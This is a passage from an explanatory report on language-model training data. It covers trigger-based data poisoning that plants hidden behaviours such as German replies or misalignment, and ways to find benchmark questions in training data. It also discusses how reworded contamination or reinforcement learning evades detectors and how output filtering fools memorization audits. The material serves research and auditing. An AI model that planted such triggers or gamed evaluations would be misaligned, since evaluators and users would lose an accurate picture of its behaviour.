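The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time in that test, so the increase is smaller than in the other cases.

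Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a number sequence) and the trigger (the name Michael), so training can link the trait to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model, because the task is a much larger part of each example. The trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number sequences. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only good explanation. In the regression model, the share L of the trait that appears in conversations containing the trigger is

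L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c), with a much smaller than c. The team used a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, whereas adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

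The team's other experiments mostly fit this explanation. Replacing all the clean number sequences with general instructions eliminated the German replies, while replacing half only reduced them. In the misalignment experiment, however, one common instruction dataset was similar enough to raise the rate from 6.7 to 9.7 percent. The explanation is also incomplete. With 50,000 or more poisoned examples, Gemma learned to answer in German without any clean data, which the regression model does not predict.

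### Why screening single documents can miss the harm

A filter that scores documents one at a time can find harm that is visible in a single document. No such filter would have revealed the harm in the German experiment, because the effect depended on what else was in the training set. Neither the poisoned nor the clean examples produced the behaviour on their own, so even a test model trained on only the suspicious batch would not have shown it.

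Similarity checks don't solve the problem either. The poisoned and clean examples use the same format, and the effect is strongest when they match closely, so a search for groups of unusually similar examples would probably put the two kinds together. Deduplication would keep most of the examples because their numbers differ.

Altered copies of a private passage are a milder case of the same problem. Each copy may look like an ordinary document, but together they can make a model memorize the passage. Deduplication compares documents with one another, so a looser similarity threshold would catch more of these copies. Poisoned number sequences are harder to catch because nothing visible in them corresponds to the harm.

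A developer could instead train a small model on a sample of the full mixture and examine its behaviour. This check would miss a backdoor if nobody tried the trigger, since the German replies never appeared when the prompt lacked the name. The sample could also contain too few poisoned examples to have an effect. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour.

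Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify where data came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from several sources. They have not tested this as a defence, but one of their experiments supports the idea. Deleting the names from all examples reduced German replies to zero in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90 percent. A developer can delete a trigger that is a name or a tag, but can't remove one that is a subject, such as medicine or law, without losing the data. The experiments also used two small language models, a simple image classifier and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves. Most of the training changed only a small set of added parameters, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of a large model.

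## Searching training data for test questions

Training data can also contain the questions that evaluators later use to test the model. An auditor who holds the data can search for them directly. That auditor is usually the developer, which has an interest in a high score. Outsiders can repeat the search only for the few models with public data, such as Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. If a developer shares its data privately, outsiders can't tell from a search what the developer left out.

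### Overlap rules

Nearly all developers that describe their search look for shared runs of words or characters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* lists the search rules used for nine model releases. The stated run lengths range from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 13 is the most common. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check on meaning, and it doesn't explain how the check works.

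The developer also has to decide how much of a question must match, whether the answer counts, and what to delete. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers split each test item into question, answer and any accompanying passage, so that a document containing only the question scores lower than one containing the whole item. Their software finds a shared run of 8 tokens and extends the match from it. Rare runs count for more than common ones, and short questions have to match more closely than long ones. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

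The team removed 88,625 documents, which together contained 197,149 matches with test questions. About 87 percent of the matches scored at least 0.95, so they were nearly exact copies. The search found no matches for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the team acknowledges that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

An auditor can also keep the training data and drop the affected questions from the test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports using both methods. The first check rescored the models without any question that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data. The second deleted the matching 0.13 percent of 630 million training rows and retrained the models. The paper concludes that contamination could not explain the benefit of its data-selection method. This holds for verbatim copies, but both checks would have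 missed a reworded question.

Synthetic data makes rewording more likely, because a language model may paraphrase a test question in its source material. The pipeline in *Legal-R1* (2026) therefore compares the source texts with the test, using runs of 20, before a model writes training questions from them.

Matching similar words as well as identical ones helps a little. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens of web text for ten-token pieces of 2,564 test questions. Exact matching flagged 338 questions. Allowing similar words flagged 36 more, and the team inspected these and judged 29 to be genuine matches. Of the 29, 18 had small changes such as an extra comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. The method compares texts word by word, so it doesn't match "U.S." with "United States".

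### Reworded questions

An early demonstration of how much rewording matters came from Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword the questions of three popular tests so that n-gram overlap no longer detected them. They then trained models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded questions and scored them on the originals:

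| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval at the time. Translation worked too, though less evenly. Training on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions raised the MMLU score to 80.9 percent, while training on HumanEval solutions in the programming language C raised the HumanEval score only to 48.2 percent. These models saw a version of every test question, 16 times each for MMLU, so the results show what a dishonest developer could achieve. Accidental contamination would normally raise scores less.

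Yang and colleagues also tested whether embeddings could find the reworded questions. No single similarity threshold worked for every subject. A threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions. An embedding model trained mainly on English was almost useless for the Chinese versions.

Their remedy uses embeddings only to make a shortlist. For each test question, the software retrieves the k training items with the highest cosine similarity, and a strong language model then judges whether each one is a version of the question. On the three MMLU subjects they examined, this method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. Searching for matching runs of ten words scored 0. Half of the test pairs were random, so false alarms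 were easy to avoid.

The team applied the method to real datasets and found reworded versions of 8.5 to 18.9 percent of the HumanEval questions in samples from three public pretraining collections. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 12.8 percent of the HumanEval questions. A developer that trains on another model's output can therefore contaminate its data by accident.

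### The search of Olmo 3's data

*Soft Contamination* ran the largest search of this kind. It embedded a 1 percent sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the model's post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, in two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It looked for semantic duplicates of the questions in four tests, and calls training on such duplicates soft contamination.

They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, so the definition covers more than rewordings. One question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks whether two lists have an element in common. A training exercise that asks for all the common elements is a duplicate, because anyone who can list them can also tell whether there are any. Another MBPP question asks for the largest surplus of zeros over ones within any stretch of a binary string.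 Its duplicate in the training data asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The two look quite different, but the same algorithm solves both.

For each question in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, the team shortlisted the most similar 0.1 percent of items in each of five training datasets. It gave up to 100 candidates from each dataset to a Gemini model. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

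The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to validate the first judge. The judge recognized at least 96 percent of the pairs they had labelled as the same task. It did worse when the test question was a special case of the training item, missing 30.4 percent of those pairs for CodeForces and 16.5 percent for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicates in any category.

The search found at least one duplicate for 75.9 percent of CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because the judge missed duplicates more often than it wrongly flagged pairs, and the search covered only part of the data. It is less clear that the CodeForces figure is a lower bound. With 500 candidates per problem, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent would give about 78 percent of problems at least one false match if errors were independent. The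 second judge should have removed many such errors, but the hand-labelled validation covers only the first judge. The MBPP result is safer because about 40 percent of the shortlisted pairs were judged duplicates, far too many for false alarms to explain.

The team then ran published filters on the confirmed pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.52% | 0.27% |
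| GPT-3's 13-word rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The last row also includes several methods not shown here, such as MinHash and tools for detecting copied code. These rates probably understate how well the filters work on raw data, because the Olmo team had already removed some of the easy matches. But adding more filters of the same type would not solve the problem.

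Simple searches are still worth running. The researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and has since corrected the error.

### Why retrieval comes before judging

Although the judge is much better than a similarity threshold, showing it every training item instead of a shortlist is a bad idea because duplicates are rare. *Soft Contamination* estimates that about 4 in 10,000 training items are duplicates of any given MBPP question. If a judge with a false-alarm rate of 5.5 percent compared 10,000 items with one question, it would wrongly flag about 550 of the 9,996 non-duplicates and correctly flag at most 4 items, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

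If the auditor first retrieves the most similar 0.1 percent, or 10 items, about 4 of them are duplicates at the 40 percent rate found for MBPP. The judge wrongly flags 5.5 percent of the other 6, which is about one item for every three questions searched.

The figure of 550 is too pessimistic for a real dataset. The researchers measured the 5.5 percent false-alarm rate on 20 preselected MBPP pairs, each judged ten times, in which the training item solved part of the test question. Most of a web collection is text like recipes and news, which a judge would rarely mistake for a Python exercise. Still, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04 percent for even half of the flags to be correct.

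Some judges may be that accurate. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA tested a retrieve-then-judge system on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, mixed with a similar number of unrelated items from the same fields. The 13 kinds of alteration included typing errors, cropping, paraphrases and translations. The judge caught 87.5 percent of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, and 79.1 percent of those from GPQA Diamond. It wrongly flagged one unrelated item. NVIDIA did not choose the alterations to defeat its own system, so this was not an adaptive test.

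Even with an accurate judge, checking every training sample against every benchmark question would be too expensive. NVIDIA's figures imply about 23 million post-training samples and 30,000 benchmark questions, or roughly 700 billion pairs. The company instead shortlists pairs by shared runs of words and by embedding similarity, to catch both questions copied into longer texts and paraphrases. The judge then classifies each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or just similar in style. It rated about 3 percent of the shortlisted pairs as severe contamination, and NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 percent of the total.

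A short list of retrieved items also causes misses, because the judge checks only the items on it. In the Olmo 3 search, only 28.4 percent of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9 percent had one among their top 100 matches. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest match in CodeAlpaca, so they may have missed some of its reworded questions.

### What training on duplicates does

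Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raised a score. To measure their effect, *Soft Contamination* trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test's questions and scored it on both halves. The duplicates came with worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

The effect was largest on MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. Its duplicates kept each puzzle's essential logic but changed the story. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on both halves, about as much as with exact copies. On MBPP, accuracy on the half without duplicates rose from 46.4 to 53.6 percent. Duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

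Training on similar items that weren't duplicates didn't produce these gains. Training on the non-duplicates closest to each test changed accuracy by less than 3 points on MuSR and MBPP and lowered it by 14 points on ZebraLogic. The MuSR result is weaker evidence because nothing in the searched data resembled a MuSR mystery, and the highest cosine similarity was about 0.4. It shows that loosely related text doesn't help, but not whether training on different but closely similar murder mysteries would.

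The team also tried a more realistic amount of contamination. It took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. That matches the estimated natural rate of 4 in 10,000 per question. After ten passes through the data, the models had these accuracies on the 125 held-out mysteries:

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
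|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates therefore added 10 to 11 points on questions that had no duplicates in the training set. All three differences were statistically significant. However, the two Olmo models were about equal at the fifth pass, and part of the gap between them arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

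The rate is natural only in a limited sense. The researchers estimated it from short Python exercises, which are common in training data, and applied it to murder mysteries, which they did not find there. Because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, duplicates also made up 5 percent of the training set. The experiment shows that this amount of exposure can raise scores, but it does not show that Olmo 3's published scores are 10 points too high.

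These results also undermine the practice of dropping contaminated questions from a test and reporting the score on the rest. If duplicates of some questions raise accuracy on the others, the remaining score is still inflated. To get an uninflated score, the auditor would have to remove the duplicates from the training data and retrain the model.

### Cheating or learning

The 500 duplicates were different puzzles of the same type as the held-out mysteries, so training on them and then doing better on the held-out set was much like practising on old exam papers before a new exam, which isn't cheating. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50 percent, and Olmo 3 started at 49.8 percent. By the end, the model trained with the duplicates had begun to learn the task, while the model trained without them was still close to guessing.

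Many of the duplicates in Olmo 3's real data also look more like practice than leaked questions. Among the confirmed pairs, 63 percent for CodeForces and 43 percent for MBPP were different problems with the same algorithm. Restatements and paraphrases in the same language made up only 25 and 22 percent, respectively. Even a paraphrase may be a coincidence, because many people have written an exercise about removing the odd numbers from a list.

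Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, separate the two cases by asking whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. If so, the question leaked, even if someone reworded it. If the training data merely contains the same pattern, they see the problem as a change in what the score measures. A high MBPP score after practice on similar exercises is fair evidence that a model can write short Python functions, but poor evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems. The score can also mislead anyone comparing two models if only one had the practice.

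*Soft Contamination* similarly accepts that a developer might reasonably try to cover every common task in training, but says the developer should disclose this when reporting scores. The paper describes benchmark gains as confounded rather than illusory, and considers the contamination it found accidental. A developer that deliberately rewords a private test and trains on it is cheating even if the model learns something useful.

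It is less clear whether problems that differ only in their numbers count as contamination. Yang and colleagues found such pairs between the official training and test sets of GSM-8K and left the question open. Angulo and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much such pairs matter. Before scoring a model, the evaluator chooses changes that should not affect the difficulty, such as new names and numbers, and then reports the scores on the original questions alongside those on the changed ones. A clear drop on the changed questions suggests that the model relied on familiar patterns.

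*Soft Contamination* recommends also reporting the score on a related test as a control. Training on MBPP duplicates raised Olmo 3's HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, so the model had learned something that carried over to other programming questions. For MuSR, the control was a set of detective stories called TrueDetective, and the score stayed about the same. The team reads this as a sign of shallow generalization, meaning improvement on one test that doesn't carry over to related ones. But Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24, so the stories may have been too hard for any improvement to show.

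## Detecting contamination from the model alone

An outsider who can't search the training data can still question the model and, if its weights are public, calculate the probability it assigns to any text. Contamination detectors for this situation check for unusually high probability on test items, recall of their exact wording, or a gap between scores on original and altered questions.

Training on a text usually raises the probability that a model assigns to it. The simplest probability detector, called Loss, averages the log-probability per token of an answer o to a question q:

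φ(q, o) = (1/|o|) · log P(o | q)

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the answer, and a higher φ suggests that the model trained on the item. Min-K% averages only the least likely 20 percent of tokens, and Max-K% only the most likely 20 percent. LiRA divides the model's score by a reference model's score to allow for answers that are easy for any model to predict.

Recall detectors give the model the first part of a test question and check whether it continues with the original wording. Other detectors compare original and altered questions, as Angulo and colleagues recommend. Both can work through an ordinary chat interface, whereas probability detectors need probabilities that companies selling access to a model often withhold.

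### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Researchers usually test detectors on a model they trained themselves, so they know which questions were in its training data. They then report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen question from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen question outside it, with ties counting half.

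Suppose a detector gives three trained-on questions the scores 9, 7 and 4, and three unseen questions the scores 8, 3 and 2. The trained-on question scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A detector with a good AUROC can still be of little use, because AUROC reflects performance across every threshold, including those with very high false-alarm rates. In the example, the threshold must be above 8 to avoid flagging any unseen question, and the detector then catches only one of the three trained-on questions.

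### Training on reworded questions

Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about dishonest developers in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*. They pointed out that nobody had tested contamination detectors against a developer trying to evade them. To run such a test, they trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on ordinary instructions mixed with half of the questions from four benchmarks. They trained one version on the original questions and another on reworded ones.

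When each question appeared five times in the training data, the originals raised accuracy on those questions by an average of 43 percentage points, and the reworded versions raised it by 15. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best of five detectors caught 21 percent of the original questions. None caught more than 1.6 percent of the reworded ones, compared with 1 percent for guessing.

Access to the training data helped, but less so when the questions were heavily reworded. The language-model judge that Yang and colleagues designed to search training data found over 97 percent of the reworded questions. After heavier rewording, it found between 12 and 50 percent, depending on the benchmark. Training on the questions it missed still raised accuracy by 8 points.

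### Reinforcement learning weakens the signal

Developers of reasoning models usually train them first to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers the model generates itself. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning hides contamination from fine-tuning. They used ten detectors and six benchmarks of mathematics and science questions. They put half of each benchmark's questions, 622 in all, into the fine-tuning data three times each, with solutions from a stronger model, alongside 10,000 other examples. They held out the other half for comparison.

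An outsider wouldn't have the training solutions, so the team had each model answer every question eight times and scored those answers. The first two columns below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after reinforcement learning on clean questions. The last column is for a separate experiment, in which the team trained four finished reasoning models on the benchmark questions as the final step.

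| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After | Contamination last |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 58.1% |
| Max-K% | 69.8% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Question completion | 52.8% | 52.2% | 53.1% |

Before reinforcement learning, LiRA had an average AUROC of 89.13 percent, and the three simpler probability detectors averaged about 73 percent. Afterwards, all ten detectors had a lower average AUROC. With longer reinforcement learning (156 steps), the simpler probability detectors fell to about 50 percent. LiRA's AUROC fell more steeply on another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 87.3 to 63.6 percent.

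The contaminated Qwen model kept much of its advantage after reinforcement learning, though some of it seems to have faded. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 8.8 points higher than a model with clean fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report a 7.1-point lead afterwards, but that compares it with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Against a clean model with the same reinforcement learning, the lead was 5.0 points. The equivalent lead for Llama was 6.3 points.

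### Why the gap shrinks

Wang and colleagues attribute the concealment to clipping, a feature of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, and of many similar methods. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, then makes the better ones more likely. To keep training stable, it compares how likely each token is under the new and old versions of the model. Clipping stops a token from influencing the update once that ratio has moved too far. The detectors rely on this gap:

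G = (average loss on unseen questions) − (average loss on trained-on questions)

Loss here is −φ, measured only on correct answers. Correct answers vary more for unseen questions than for trained-on ones, and clipping mostly removes the influence of unusual correct answers. According to the team's analysis, loss then falls faster on unseen questions than on trained-on questions, so G shrinks.

The experiments support clipping as the cause. GRPO reduced the Loss detector's AUROC from 75.5 to 61.3 percent with clipping, but only to 73.3 percent without it. A second method, RAFT++, gave 57.6 percent with clipping and 74.4 percent without. Extra supervised fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the contamination either, so more training alone doesn't explain the effect. The mathematical argument is less secure because it assumes that reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions themselves,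 whereas the main experiment used other questions.

### Contamination as the last step

When the contamination came last, most detectors performed close to chance. LiRA scored between 52 and 66 percent across the four models, whose benchmark scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The probability of the models' answers had risen about equally for trained-on and unseen questions, so there was little difference to detect. This also suggests that the models had learned something general from the worked solutions, which may explain some of the rise in benchmark scores.

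Results for single benchmarks in this study are noisy. Each AIME mathematics contest has 30 problems, so the team compared 15 trained-on questions with 15 unseen ones. With samples that small, a detector no better than chance would often score between 30 and 70 percent. The averages are more reliable, and the broad pattern appeared in several models.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers publish intermediate versions of their models. An auditor could then run the detectors on a version from before reinforcement learning, where the detectors worked better. This would depend on the developer publishing the real intermediate versions, and it wouldn't help detect contamination introduced in the last step of training.

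### Combining weak evidence from many questions

An auditor often needs to know only whether a developer trained on a benchmark, not which questions it used. A detector that is barely better than guessing on one question may still be useful when averaged over hundreds. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many questions, m, an auditor needs for an 80 percent chance of detection at a 5 percent false-alarm rate:

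m ≈ (2.49 / (α · d))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model trained on, and d is the difference between the average scores of trained-on and unseen questions, in standard deviations of the unseen scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 60 percent corresponds to a d of about 0.36. The auditor would then need about 190 questions if the model had trained on half the benchmark, but about 4,800 if it had trained on a tenth. GPQA Diamond, one of Wang's six benchmarks, has only 198 questions.

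The formula is a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found its results unreliable in all nine valid settings they tested, because the approximation behind it is inaccurate for the small numbers of questions the formula produced. It also assumes the auditor knows how unseen questions of the same kind would score.

Finding such questions is difficult in practice. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) used 25 models to test three detectors that combine evidence across a dataset. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, even though nobody was trying to hide contamination. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a suspect set with a set the model has never seen. It worked well when the two sets came from the same source. But it wrongly concluded that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP, possibly because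 those questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used for comparison.

The second method generates its own comparison text, which was too unrealistic when the method had only 2,000 documents to learn from. With nearly the full datasets, it gave 23 correct results out of 32, up from 12. The third method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model another item from the same dataset makes it less confident. Its scores were similar for the training and test portions of a dataset, so they couldn't show which portion a model had trained on.

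Tests of new detectors can have the same flaw. *LaRA* (2026) tests its detector, which examines a model's internal activity, on 30 problems from each model's reinforcement learning data and 30 from AIME 2026. A detector could separate those two groups by style or subject, even if it couldn't tell whether a model had trained on a problem.

### Altered questions without reasoning

Dekoninck and colleagues found that rewording the test questions doesn't expose a model trained on reworded copies. Their contaminated model was still 15 points ahead of the clean one on a newly reworded test. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that changing the numbers as well works better. Their method also makes the model answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that has learned to associate a question with its answer may still get the original right, but should do worse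 on a new version with a different answer.

In one example, a 12-inch stack of six books has 80 pages to the inch, so each book averages 160 pages. The altered version has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so the average is 270. The arithmetic is equally hard, but having memorized the answer 160 no longer helps.

Lan and colleagues first tested two mathematics models whose developers had confirmed training them on the training questions from two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They reworded those questions to simulate a test whose wording differs from the training data. Without reasoning, the Qwen model got 43.1 percent of the reworded MATH questions right, but only 31.3 percent when the numbers were also changed. On GSM1K, a similar benchmark published after the model was trained, it got 23.3 percent of the original questions right and 22.2 percent of the altered ones.

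They then trained two models on reworded versions of half of a question set and afterward applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. The method gave the trained-on half a "contamination confidence" close to 1 and the other half between 0.50 and 0.64. This is the best evidence that an outsider can detect reworded contamination even after reinforcement learning.

The confidence figure needs careful reading. It converts a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large without contamination) into the strongest evidence that the p-value could represent:

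B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) and confidence = B / (1 + B)

Here e is about 2.718, and the formula applies when p is below 1/e. A p-value of 0.05 gives a B of about 2.5 and a confidence of 0.71. But that confidence assumes a 50 percent chance of contamination before the test. An auditor who started at 10 percent would end at no more than about 21 percent.

The method has so far been built for numerical questions, and companies may not let outsiders switch off a model's reasoning. Lan and colleagues argue that keeping the altered questions private protects the test from a developer who knows how it works. Such a developer could still narrow the gap by training on many numerical variants of each question, but this would also begin to teach the model how to solve the problem.

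### When recall is good evidence

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a benchmark, it has probably trained on that passage. Short or predictable passages are much weaker evidence. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, gave seven open models the first part of problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. When the models saw 80 percent of a problem, they completed the rest exactly 8.6 percent of the time. The rate was 6.2 percent for AIME 2026 alone, which was held after all seven models were released. Many AIME problems end with a stock request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. When the models saw only 40 or 60 percent of a problem, they never completed it exactly.

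The test also misses contamination. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems in MATH-500, another benchmark, when given the first 60 percent of each one. DeepSeek trained that model further to build one of its reasoning models, and Anand found that the new model completed only 2.6 percent. The new model may have kept some benefit from the earlier exposure, but the experiment didn't measure that.

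A model may also need the right prompt before it reproduces anything. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that varied the prompts automatically. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects, each with a known human-written fix. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it.

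For the audit, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to adjust its approach. GPT-5 was given each task's description, fix and tests, so it could have revealed the answer while questioning the models. A second model therefore checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description.

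The published examples vary in strength. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task description and the corrected code, which is hard to explain without training exposure. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, but that comment was in the software before the fix, which deleted it. The quotation is good evidence that the model trained on the project's code, but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

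A successful search for remembered text is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose questioning uncovers a distinctive fix for 30 percent of the tasks a model trained on and 0.1 percent of those it didn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the model trained on a task by 300, while a failure reduces them by only about 30 percent. OpenAI did not report how many tasks were affected, so its audit shows that all three models were contaminated but not how much this raised their scores. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended a newer benchmark, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

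### The Claude Mythos Preview analysis

Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and tried to estimate how much memorization affected them. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5, citing their system card.

The system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes how Anthropic checked the model's results on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks for memorization. A Claude model compared each proposed fix with the original and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the proposed fix came from memory. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the tested models, Anthropic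 removed that task for all of them.

Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original lead was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 9.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. A substantial lead remained at every threshold, and Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement, but acknowledged that Mythos Preview had probably memorized some of the harder tasks.

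Trying every threshold doesn't help if the detector can't recognize most of the memorized solutions. Suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 tasks. A new model has the same ability but has also memorized 75 of the other 100, so it leads 95 percent to 80 percent. The detector gives high scores to 15 of the memorized solutions, which copy the original code. The other 60 use the remembered idea in new code and score about the same as honest solutions. Removing the 15 reduces the lead from 15 points to about 12. A stricter threshold removes honest solutions and the remaining memorized ones at about the same rate, so the lead stays at about 12 points on average, even though all of it comes from memorization.

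This example shows that a stable lead is weak evidence against memorization unless the detector's miss rate has been measured. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview's lead came from memorization. Anthropic's analysis does not give a miss rate, but the company could estimate one by training a model on known fixes and counting how many of the resulting solutions the detector flags.

Anthropic's better argument is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. Those results don't depend on the detector. But the contamination analysis includes no figures for them, so readers can't tell whether the improvement was as large as on the public benchmarks.

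CharXiv Reasoning is a set of questions about charts in research papers. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs in its training data, so staff rewrote 100 items to have different answers and published a comparison of scores on the two versions. Mythos Preview scored higher on the new items than on the originals, which suggests that memorization didn't inflate its original score much. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did too, so the new items may have been slightly easier, and that could hide a small benefit from memorization. Anthropic also found many images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, in its training data. It couldn't write comparable variants for most of those questions, so it left the benchmark out of the system card.

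## Auditing a model for memorized text

Auditors also want to know whether a model can reproduce text other than benchmark questions, such as personal records, copyrighted books or documents that its developer has promised to delete. As in the recall tests described above, they usually give the model the first part of a passage (the prefix) and compare its continuation with the real second part (the suffix). In the standard version, each part is 50 tokens long, the model always picks its most likely next token, and only an exact match counts.

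Fifty tokens is about 37 English words, long enough to make chance matches rare. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 percent would produce all 50 in only about 0.5 percent of attempts (0.9^50).

Liu and colleagues call a successful match a "completion", which shows that the model can produce the text when given the prefix. They call it an "extraction" only if the auditor has also confirmed that the text is in the training data, normally by searching the data. An outsider who can't search the data has to infer that the text was there, and may be wrong. A chatbot will repeat a sentence on request whether or not the sentence was in its training data, and many models can continue a list of Roman numerals that they have never seen.

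### Exact, approximate and probabilistic recovery

Exact matching was the usual rule until Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed its weakness in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They built a filter that makes the model choose a different token whenever the next one would complete a fixed-length run of tokens from the training data. The filter blocked every exact copy of that length, but the models then produced close copies with different punctuation, spacing or spelling, or with "&" in place of "and". A company could therefore pass an exact-match audit by filtering its model's output, without changing what the model has memorized.

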